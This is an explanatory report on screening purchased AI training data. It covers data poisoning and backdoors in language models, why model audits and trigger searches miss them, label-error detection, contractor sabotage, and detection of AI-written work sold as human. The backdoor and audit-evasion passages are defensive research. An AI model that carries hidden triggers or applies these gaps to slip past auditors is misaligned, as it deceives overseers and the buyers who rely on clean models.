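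Its other predictions were less accurate. It predicted 22% for Reagan, but the real figure was 98.4%. It predicted a rise for New York City, but training produced a steep fall. The researchers also reported the best result from a range of strength settings, and a broker could not choose that setting without already knowing the answer. Every item in these datasets carried the bias, whereas a broker would mostly receive mixed files, which the researchers left for future work.

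However the broker runs its trial, the buyer may be using a different model. Draganov and colleagues trained three more models on the same pro-Reagan data. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of the test answers, Llama 3.1 8B in 74% and Gemma-4-12B in 6%. A broker that tested the data on Gemma could have approved it for a buyer planning to train Qwen.

Testing the data on the buyer's own model would solve this, but buyers rarely want to share their model before a deal. *SecDVA (2026)* describes a cryptographic procedure, run through a trading platform, that estimates a dataset's value to a buyer's model while keeping both private. The seller could still submit one dataset for the test and deliver another, so the platform has to ensure that they match. A valuation can also miss a backdoor, since a well-made backdoor doesn't affect the model's ordinary performance.

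### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

An auditor with a trained model has to guess what to ask it. Draganov and colleagues asked the poisoned models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged every test of the simple pro-Reagan attack, but also 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool that questions a model over several steps, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from the clean one.

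*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) later tested audits on a larger scale, using about 800 backdoored models built for the study, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. The most successful method was a simple one that added each of about 24,000 candidate words to a set of prompts and ranked the words by how often they set off the behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

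That result makes the method look better than it is, since the researchers had put the trigger on the list. An auditor could try every word in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase or every topic. Three more sophisticated search methods, which had no list, never found the trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but many models without a backdoor have such strings too. In one model, 97% of random candidates set off the bad behaviour, so the true trigger did not stand out. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that misbehaves this easily as suspicious. Most of their models were also trained on data that was 10% poison, a far higher share than an attacker needs.

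An auditor does better with the original model to compare. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied attacks that insert a chosen name or sentence whenever a model does a particular task, such as writing verse. Their audit needs only the outputs of the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Give both models prompts from 141 kinds of task, and pick the three tasks where their predictions of the next word differ most.
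2. Collect answers from both models on those three tasks, and look for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's.
3. Flag the model if such a word turns up in at least 60% of its answers on a task.

They tested the audit on 108 models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The attack worked well in 53 of these models, putting the planted content in at least 60% of answers, and the audit correctly reported the affected task in 45 of those 53. Across all 108 models, it was correct for 56. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept recurring in its answers. Collecting the fine-tuned model's answers on one task took about 2.3 minutes on a high-end GPU.

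This is probably the most useful of these audits for a broker, because someone who trains a trial model on a vendor's file always has the version from before the training. But the audit depends on its list of tasks. When the affected task was left off the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also identified eight of 12 poisoned models when the ordinary data covered 20 kinds of task, but at most two when the data covered 40 or 100. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, but generating the answers took 3.3 times as much computation.

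All these success rates come from backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. *The Model Organism Lottery (2026)* found that regenerating the training data for a planted behaviour in a different way made the behaviour consistently harder to read from the model's internal signals. An attacker's backdoor may therefore be easier or harder to find than the test cases, and nobody can tell which in advance.

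### From a bad model back to a seller

A buyer who finds a backdoor will want to know which data caused it. Influence estimates are meant to identify that data by calculating how much each training item pushed the model towards a given output. *Where Did It Go Wrong? (2025)* tested such methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a small number of planted bad examples, including backdoors. The test needed planted examples because nobody knows which items in a real collection caused a given output.

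These estimates can't screen a new listing on their own, because they require an example of the bad behaviour and a model that has already learned from the data. *Influcoder (2026)*, which offers an approximation 18 times faster than its quickest comparable rival, says ordinary methods require too much computation to be practical for modern training sets. The estimates are also too weak as evidence to justify banning a seller. *From Reweighting to Rewriting (2026)* cites several studies in which they only weakly matched the actual effect of removing items or changing their weight in training. A high score is a reason to inspect an item, and perhaps to retrain without it.

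A broker can sometimes trace the source with less work by comparing what affected customers bought. Suppose an exchange lists 200 datasets and each customer buys ten at random. If one customer reports a backdoor, there are ten suspects. If a second reports the same backdoor, both must have bought the poisoned dataset, and on average they will share only 0.4 others. With a third report, the average falls to about 0.02, so the broker can be fairly sure which dataset is poisoned without examining any of the data. Real purchases cluster on popular datasets, which makes the overlap less informative. The method fails for data made to order for one customer, which accounts for much of a labelling company's work.

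A labelling company has a different advantage because it knows who wrote each item. Suppose a poisoner controls 50 contractor accounts, and each submits 200 answers, five of them poisoned. An inspector who reads 120 of the 10,000 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned answer, but will probably find only about three, which implicates three accounts. If the company then finds that all 50 accounts are paid through one bank account, it can remove all their answers. A buyer who has only the merged file can't link answers to accounts, so they would remove the three poisoned answers and keep the other 247.

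Comparing sellers with each other can also expose a bad one. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources (2019)* proposed a method for training on data from several suppliers, some of them corrupt. The method beat the alternatives in many of the paper's tests, especially when the corruption was heavy, and was almost never significantly worse. But such comparisons rely on bad sources looking different overall, and a few hundred well-disguised documents would hardly change a large seller's averages. Sellers may also manipulate the comparison, as *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Decentralized Gradient Marketplaces (2025)* shows in simulated markets for model updates.

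Shared records cannot protect the first buyers. In Mano and colleagues' simulation, a market with identity checks and shared fraud records, but no inspection before sale, had far fewer bad purchases than one with no third party. But each seller who got bad data through harmed three buyers at once, compared with 1.9 in the market with no third party. This was because buyers favoured sellers with clean records, including the few uncaught frauds, and a seller can copy a file for any number of customers. Adding inspection before sale reduced the figure to 1.2. The simulated inspection stopped 90% of bad data, whereas the best filter in Draganov and colleagues' main tests caught less than 6% of the poison.

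## How are wrong labels caught, and what gets past the checks?

Poisoned data may be rare, but wrong labels turn up in ordinary datasets that nobody has attacked. How easily an inspector can catch them depends on what caused them.

Suppose a labelling company pays contractors to mark programming answers "correct" or "incorrect". Careful contractors make most of their errors on hard answers, where several of them may make the same mistake. Careless contractors also get easy answers wrong, and often finish unusually fast. Careful contractors can also disagree on questions of taste. A saboteur can imitate any of these patterns, but is hardest to catch when he labels everything accurately except the items he wants to corrupt.

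### Gold items

A gold item is a task with a known answer, which the company hides among ordinary tasks to test a worker. If each gold item has four options, a worker who guesses every answer will pass five in a row with probability (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%. A worker who guesses on half the tasks and gets the other half right will pass all five about 9.5% of the time.

Strict pass marks also fail some honest workers. A worker who is right 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of passing all five checks. Allowing one miss raises that chance to 92%, while the guesser's chance rises to only 1.6%.

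But gold items are unlikely to catch someone who mislabels one rare category. If that category makes up 1% of the tasks and the company picks gold items at random, there is a 95% chance that none of the five belongs to it. The company would need about 300 gold items for a 95% chance of including even one, and one wrong label would look like an honest mistake. The company could add gold items for rare categories, but a saboteur might choose a category that isn't on the company's list, such as answers that use one obscure software library.

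Workers may also learn to recognise gold items that the company reuses. If a question has no agreed answer, the company can't turn it into a gold item.

### Asking more than one person

A company can also give the same item to several people and take the majority answer. If three workers each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but the labour costs three times as much as with one worker.

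The company also learns how often its workers agree, but the raw figure can mislead. Suppose two workers each mark 90% of answers "correct" and agree on 90% of items. Even if they had ignored the answers and marked at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 82%. The usual statistic, kappa, removes this chance agreement:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

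Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than the raw agreement of 90%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

High agreement doesn't prove labels are right. Workers who misread an instruction in the same way will agree with each other, and so will accounts that one person controls.

A worker-reliability model goes further by estimating how far to trust each person. Many such models build on a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

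1. Take the majority label for each item as a provisional answer.
2. For each worker, count how often they gave each label when the provisional answer was "correct", and how often when it was "incorrect".
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to workers with better records.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

Suppose one worker with an estimated accuracy of 95% marks an answer "correct", and two with an estimated accuracy of 60% each mark it "incorrect". If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "correct" are 19 to 2.25, a probability of about 89%, so the model would choose "correct" despite the majority vote.

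These models can also catch the saboteur who passes the gold items. If he labels 1,000 items and corrupts a category that makes up 1% of them, he gives about ten wrong labels. If two other people label every item, his record will show that he disagreed with them on nearly everything in that category. But if the company double-checks only one item in 20, it will probably see at most one of those ten labels. The models assume that most workers do better than chance and make their mistakes independently, so a coordinated majority can make the honest workers look unreliable.

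### Confident learning

An exchange that receives a finished file usually has one label per item and no record of who gave it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a method that needs only the items and their labels. It estimates the joint distribution of given and true labels, meaning the share of items that have each combination of the two:

1. Train a model on the file and have it estimate the probability of each label for each item. The estimate for an item must come from a model that did not train on that item, so the inspector trains several models on different parts of the file.
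2. For each label, average the probability that the model assigns to it across the items that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Assign each item to the label whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches more than one, choose the label with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count each combination of given and estimated true label, and scale the counts to match the number of items with each given label.

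The table applies this to eight programming answers.

| Answer | Given label | Probability of "correct" | Probability of "incorrect" | Estimated true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | Correct |
| B | Correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | Correct |
| C | Correct | 0.8 | 0.2 | Correct |
| D | Correct | 0.2 | 0.8 | Incorrect |
| E | Incorrect | 0.1 | 0.9 | Incorrect |
| F | Incorrect | 0.3 | 0.7 | Incorrect |
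| G | Incorrect | 0.4 | 0.6 | None |
| H | Incorrect | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |

The threshold for "correct" is the average of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.70. The threshold for "incorrect" is 0.65. The method flags answer D because it is labelled "correct" but has a 0.8 probability of being incorrect. It does not flag H, whose 0.6 probability of being correct is below the threshold for "correct". After scaling, the method estimates that 37.5% of the file is correct and labelled "correct", 50% is incorrect and labelled "incorrect", and 12.5% is incorrect but labelled "correct".

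The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true label. For example, a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the chances are the same for every leopard. A saboteur who mislabels only the answers that use one software library breaks this assumption. If he mislabels all of them, the model may learn that such answers are "correct", so the method would not flag them.

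Consistent honest mistakes cause the same problem. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to test document classifiers. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label. On the 40,000 test documents, confident learning found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the reviewers had judged wrong or doubtful, depending on which model it used. It found the fewest with the most accurate model, plausibly because that model had best learned the labels' mistakes.

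Even so, 40% to 57% of the documents the method flagged had a wrong or doubtful label, compared with about 12% of the whole test set. A broker can therefore use the method to choose which items to inspect first, but not to certify that a file is clean.

### How many labels are wrong

Most measured error rates come from public benchmarks, the datasets researchers use to compare models. Private training data may be better or worse, and buyers seldom publish what they find in it.

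In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to find suspected label errors in ten well-known datasets, then had crowd workers review them, with five workers per label. The workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors they reviewed. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick drawings. It was about 6% in the test images of ImageNet, probably the best-known image collection. These rates are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the method had not flagged.

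Many of the errors had no obvious correction. Most of the workers preferred the method's suggested replacement for only about half of the 2,916 bad ImageNet labels. For the rest, most thought both labels fit or neither did, or there was no majority.

Larson and Leach found errors in about 10.5% of their documents, and about half of those documents fitted none of the 16 categories. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31% for letters, and 84% of the letters that the reviewers relabelled were really memos. The dataset's creators had never published definitions of the categories. On a sample of 1,500 documents, the reviewers reached a kappa of 0.74, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement but still leaves some of their corrections debatable.

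Label error rates can be much higher in tests designed to be hard for AI. Suppose 5% of the labels in a collection are wrong, and a model matches 90% of the right labels and none of the wrong ones. If a researcher keeps only the items that the model fails, about 34% of the remaining labels will be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined this effect in image benchmarks and estimated that 47% of the labels were wrong in one part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to misclassify. It also tested its human checker on labels already known to be right or wrong. The checker missed 29% of the wrong ones, so if a check found errors in 20% of labels, the true rate would be about 28%.

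A labelling company that sells questions its customer's model can't answer faces the same problem. Scale AI helped make one such set, Humanity's Last Exam, with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research company, found that about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry answers conflicted with published research or were misleading. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

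The exam's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), estimated lower rates of expert disagreement, at 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how they treated disagreement.

*Humanity's Last Exam* had a public bounty for finding mistakes, and its makers removed every one that people correctly flagged before finalizing the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025, according to Scale AI's results page. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then had experts and AI models check all 2,500. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs only fixed the accompanying explanation, so these counts don't mean that most of the answers were wrong.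 Still, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam.

Programming benchmarks have a version of the same fault, because a program's "label" often comes from an automated test. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why OpenAI stopped using a set of coding tasks that it had itself screened for bad tests. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

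Most of the other auditors released corrections. Northcutt and colleagues published corrected test sets, Larson and Leach published a corrected collection, and FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted exam. But a corrected copy helps only the people who switch to it, and a developer that has already trained on the old labels would have to retrain.

### Spam and sabotage at labelling companies

Careless work can get past a labelling company, even though the company is in theory well placed to catch it. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts an Inc. magazine investigation into how Scale AI handled a project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The project needed experts, but internal documents described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text from chatbots. Former workers said that nobody verified degrees, that many spammers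 got paid, and that some who were removed disguised their location to return. One former manager described receiving 800 spammers in a single team, who spammed all of its tasks.

Spam on that scale could defeat majority voting. If half the workers always click "correct" and the company assigns three people at random to each item, at least two of the three will be spammers on about half the items. Those items will be marked "correct" whatever they contain.

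Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company removed spam before delivering data to customers. The documents and interviews are good evidence that a lot of spam entered the system, but not of how much reached Google.

Careless work may also have causes that the employer controls, which banning individual workers doesn't fix. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report based on the accounts of US data workers, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the workers' problems.

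Sabotage is harder to measure. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies. The contractor admitted to sometimes choosing between outputs at random and sometimes picking the worst on purpose, to damage the models' training. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating outputs too. One anonymous account can't show how common this is.

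Other raters can offset a saboteur's choices only if some of them judge the same items. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Replacing one of them with a saboteur who always picks the worse of two outputs cuts that to 64%. If only one person rates each item, every sabotaged choice goes into the data.

A reliability model can easily detect someone who always picks the worse output, and the company could reverse their answers and use them. Random choices are harder to distinguish from unusual taste. If honest raters agree with the majority 80% of the time, the company needs about 25 shared comparisons to tell an honest rater from someone choosing at random, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If honest raters agree only 65% of the time, it needs about 115.

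### What the buyer doesn't see

A labelling company can use its records of timing and past work to catch problems a buyer would miss. According to Cox, reviewers on OpenAI projects watch for contractors who finish very quickly, and are instructed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They mainly look for contractors who use AI to do their work, but haste is also a sign of careless labelling.

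A company may know a lot about its workers and still misjudge them, as Scale AI's own files show. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes documents that Business Insider found openly accessible online. They included lists that marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and identified some whom the company had banned by mistake.

A buyer typically receives only the final label, so it can't tell a unanimous vote from a two-to-one vote. The buyer could ask for each vote, the time it took and a pseudonymous ID for each worker, then run its own reliability model. This would let the buyer check the vendor's quality claims without learning workers' names, but it would also reveal that some vendors do little checking.

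A labelling company that subcontracts its work may see account names without knowing who is using them, which can leave it as uninformed as its customers. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a sharply critical essay on the researcher Antonio Casilli's website, describes reports that Scale AI recruited people with advanced credentials and left them idle while low-paid workers did the tasks. If that is accurate, a buyer who checked the recruits' degrees would have learned nothing about who labelled the data.

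Subcontracting can also undermine repeated labelling. If one firm supplies both the first labeller and the supposedly independent reviewer, the same person could do both jobs through two accounts. The two sets of labels would agree closely because they came from one person, and the labelling company would have paid for both.

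## Can a buyer tell when AI-generated data is sold as human work?

A contractor who uses a chatbot to do the work can pass many of the checks for wrong labels, because the chatbot is often right. Whether this harms the buyer depends on what the buyer wanted. Developers generate a lot of synthetic data themselves, and one that needs 10,000 correct solutions to maths problems may not mind who solved them. But it will object to paying a specialist $50 for each answer when it could have got the same answers from a chatbot for a few cents each.

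### Why it matters who did the work

Cox reports that some contractors on OpenAI projects read real users' conversations with ChatGPT, which can include personal information. If a contractor pastes one of these conversations into another company's chatbot, that company receives it without the user's consent.

The damage is greatest when the data are supposed to record what people think. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) gives the example of a survey about shampoo, which an AI agent can answer fluently and at length without having used any. The same problem affects the ratings that developers collect to teach a model which of two replies people prefer. If a chatbot picks the replies, the new model learns the chatbot's preferences. It may also pick up the chatbot's other traits, as in Cloud and colleagues' experiments with number sequences.

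Chatbots also give less varied answers than people do. In a survey about drones, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with, as an attention check. Of the 46 people suspected of using AI, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist.

The best-known warning about lost variety is a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on what they called model collapse. They trained a language model on text from an earlier version of itself and repeated this for several generations. Unusual content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense. But this happened when most of the human text was discarded each time. Later that year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data, added each generation's output to it, and found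 that the models did not collapse. They also proved that, in a simple linear model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its starting level if the datasets accumulate. To get this protection, a developer has to know which of its data are human-written, and undisclosed synthetic data make that harder.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

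Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

The instructions for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, forbid AI detectors because the tools "are not reliable". Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their comments. They also may not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their use of AI. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

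These accounts show that some contractors used AI and that their employers caught some of them, but not what share of contractors used it. Suppose a company dismisses 100 of its 10,000 contractors for using AI. It may have caught all of the 1% who cheated, or one in 20 of the 20% who did.

### How often people use AI

The most direct measurements come from online research platforms, where people take surveys and do small tasks for pay. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 workers on the platform Prolific who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The workers donated their ChatGPT histories and Prolific records, which the researchers matched by time. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

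About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The share of assisted submissions did not rise detectably between December 2022 and February 2026, and 21 people accounted for 64% of them. The 1% figure could be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the researchers left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

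Cheating carried almost no risk, whatever its true rate. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI. This puts the chance of detection, in the earlier condition for when cheating pays, close to zero.

Suspected AI use differs greatly between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with about 50 people on each. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have been running many accounts.

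Other researchers have looked for AI agents, programs that can complete a survey without human help. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, chose five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. When 211 people took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. On seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among Mechanical Turk workers. Some of these failures probably came from people who looked up or pasted answers.

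Andrew Gordon and colleagues found far fewer agents among the 5,200 respondents in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). Agents made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Gordon works for Prolific, which funded the study and built its detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool identified all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the tool because Prolific has not released it to them.

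The 1% figure is a poor guide to AI use in vendors' data, because none of these studies covers data vendors, whose contractors do different work. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and the expert writing that AI laboratories buy is both. The type of task also matters. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise text, which chatbots do well. But labelling companies probably watch their contractors more closely than most survey researchers do, which may reduce such use.

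### What a detector's warning is worth

A text detector estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote a passage. Some detectors learn from examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose likelier words than people do. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that detectors get much worse when someone paraphrases the text or when the material differs from the detector's training data. Passages that a person and a chatbot wrote together are even harder to classify.

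Even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms when synthetic items are rare. Suppose 5% of the answers in a file of 10,000 are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of human answers. It will flag 450 of the 500 synthetic answers and 475 of the 9,500 human ones. Only 450 of the 925 flagged answers, or about 49%, are synthetic. The table shows how this share changes with the amount of synthetic data in the file.

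| Synthetic share of the file | Share of flagged answers that are synthetic |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 95% |

A detector like this is more useful for cleaning a dataset than for penalizing workers. A buyer who deletes all 925 flagged answers loses 5% of the human answers and cuts the synthetic share from 5% to about 0.6%. A labelling company that refuses to pay for the flagged answers will withhold payment from honest workers more often than from cheats.

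The company can do better by counting flags for each worker. An honest worker who submits 100 answers will have about five flagged on average, and has only about a 1% chance of reaching 11 flags. A worker who pasted ten of the 100 from a chatbot has about a 92% chance. Sehgal and colleagues similarly recommend vetting workers across many studies, because a few people account for most of the AI use.

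But this calculation assumes that false alarms are random, and a detector may repeatedly misjudge the same person's style. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays. The calculation would make an honest worker whose style is often misjudged look like a habitual cheat.

Text detectors also can't check answers that contain no prose. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of assisted submissions used AI to help with choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions. Much of the data that developers buy consists of fixed-range answers, such as a click on the better of two replies.

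People mostly rely on their own judgement to spot AI-generated data. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI use. Of those 44, 28 had been alerted by the writing style and 28 by unusually fast work, while only five had used a detector. Six kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them, so anyone who later reuses those datasets will not know that some answers may be AI-generated.

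### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a chatbot's provider puts into its text. In one common design, before the model picks each word, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to mark half the vocabulary as "green", then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. A person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones. The odds of a passage of that length having 140 by chance are about one in 130 million.

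A watermark produces far fewer false alarms than a detector on long passages, but it helps much less on short ones. In a 20-word answer, at least 70% of the words would be green by chance about 6% of the time.

Watermarks are also easy to avoid. A contractor can use a model that doesn't add them, or have a second model paraphrase the text. So although a watermark is strong evidence of AI use, its absence is almost no evidence of human work. To check for a watermark, a buyer also needs the model provider's key or a checking service. A developer whose own chatbot adds watermarks would already have the key, and could at least check whether its contractors are selling it text from its own model.

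### Recording people at work

Most people who use a chatbot leave traces while they work, even if the finished text shows none. Xu and Malkin recorded survey participants' keystrokes, timing and switches between browser tabs. They suspected any participant who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. One participant pasted in the words "Ask ChatGPT", which come from a pop-up in ChatGPT's interface, and deleted them before submitting.

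Speed was a poor clue to AI use. The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Hurried work is a common warning sign, but a reviewer who looks only for it may miss people who spend time going back and forth to a chatbot.

Typing patterns are much better at exposing agents. Zhang and colleagues' typing test looks for text that appears too quickly or evenly, with too few keystrokes or with unnatural pasting. It flagged every commercial agent that had only simple instructions and none of the people tested in person. But an expert who knew all the tests built an agent that the typing test never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to finish a survey that paid $1. A survey cheat would lose money using it, but a contractor who earns $50 an answer could still profit.

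Xu and Malkin point out that retyping a chatbot's answer saves no time in a survey. In expert work it can, because a specialist might need an hour to work out a 400-word answer but only ten minutes to retype one. A version history, the saved sequence of drafts, can help a buyer detect retyping. People who are working out an answer usually go back and change things, while a retyped answer tends to grow steadily from the first word to the last. A determined cheat can still fake some corrections.

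Blocking copying and pasting may simply produce worse data. When Xu and Malkin disabled it for participants on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. Another 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Nearly 14% had no keystroke record, perhaps because they had disabled the recording.

A buyer can get reliable evidence of how the work was done only by recording it or trusting whoever does, because a vendor's logs are of little use if the vendor is cheating. Xu and Malkin hosted their survey on their university's servers, and a developer could similarly have a vendor's contractors work in the developer's own software.

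### A decade of fabricated survey answers

Op4G, a market research company in New Hampshire, recruited people to take surveys and sold the results to clients. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026), several conspirators decided in 2014 to increase revenue by fabricating data. They paid people they called "ants" a small fee to pose as genuine respondents, and some of the conspirators took many surveys themselves. The ants received instructions on how to answer the screening questions, how long to spend on each survey and how to hide their internet addresses.

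By early 2025, Op4G and a second company, Slice, had billed clients more than $10 million for work that contained false data. In the later years, about 90% of their revenue came from such data. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* reports at least 64 alleged victims, including Google. Prosecutors charged eight people, and four have pleaded guilty.

The ants were human, so a test for AI-written text would have found nothing, and their instructions were designed to get past checks on timing and location. The conspirators also mixed real answers with fake ones. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) describes how the scheme unravelled because of an insider, a chief operating officer who joined Op4G in 2022 and discovered the fraud six months later. The charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier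 penalty than any marketplace could impose, but that did little to deter people who went undetected for most of a decade.

The psychologist David Victorson had bought survey answers from Op4G for a study of mindfulness. Even after the fraud was discovered, an FBI agent told him that there was no way to know how many of the answers were fake. He collected all the data again, and his main findings held. Developers can also get fabricated records without buying them. Kaggle, a free dataset repository, has hosted patient records that appear to be invented.

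### What disclosure does to demand

Sellers' temptation to hide AI use depends on how much business they would lose by labeling their data honestly. Some evidence comes from CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models used in games, films and 3D printing. In the year to May 2026, AI-generated models made up 17.6% of its uploads but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue (CGTrader, *3D Model Market Trends 2026*, 2026). The average purchase of an AI-generated model therefore brought in about 42% as much as the average purchase of any other model.

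If the label alone caused that gap, a seller could more than double the revenue from each sale by hiding it. If poor quality caused it, hiding the label would gain the seller much less, because buyers can often spot a bad model in the preview. CGTrader's survey of buyers supports the quality explanation. In it, 20% said they had tried AI models and found them not good enough, while only 5% said the models worked well. In 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market*, CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lašaitė, says that meeting the required standard matters more than whether a person or a machine made the model. Yet CGTrader's own announcement presents the low sales as a sign that buyers distrust AI generation.

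The sales figures cannot settle this, because they do not compare the same 3D model with and without a label. They may also misclassify the sellers who matter most, those who hid their use of AI. If CGTrader relied on sellers to disclose which models were AI-generated, these sellers would count as human designers.

Buyers do not always avoid AI work. Its share of purchases on CGTrader rose from about 1% to 3.5% during the year. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an art marketplace that let AI-generated images compete with human ones. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* that buyers there moved towards the AI images. Sellers have less reason to hide AI work from buyers who are happy with it.

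Sellers have a stronger reason to hide the use of AI in training data than in 3D models. A faulty 3D model may fail on the buyer's printer, but a chatbot's opinion sold as a person's looks normal. A buyer who wants human opinions has little to go on except the label, so a seller who mislabels the data can charge the full price of human work.

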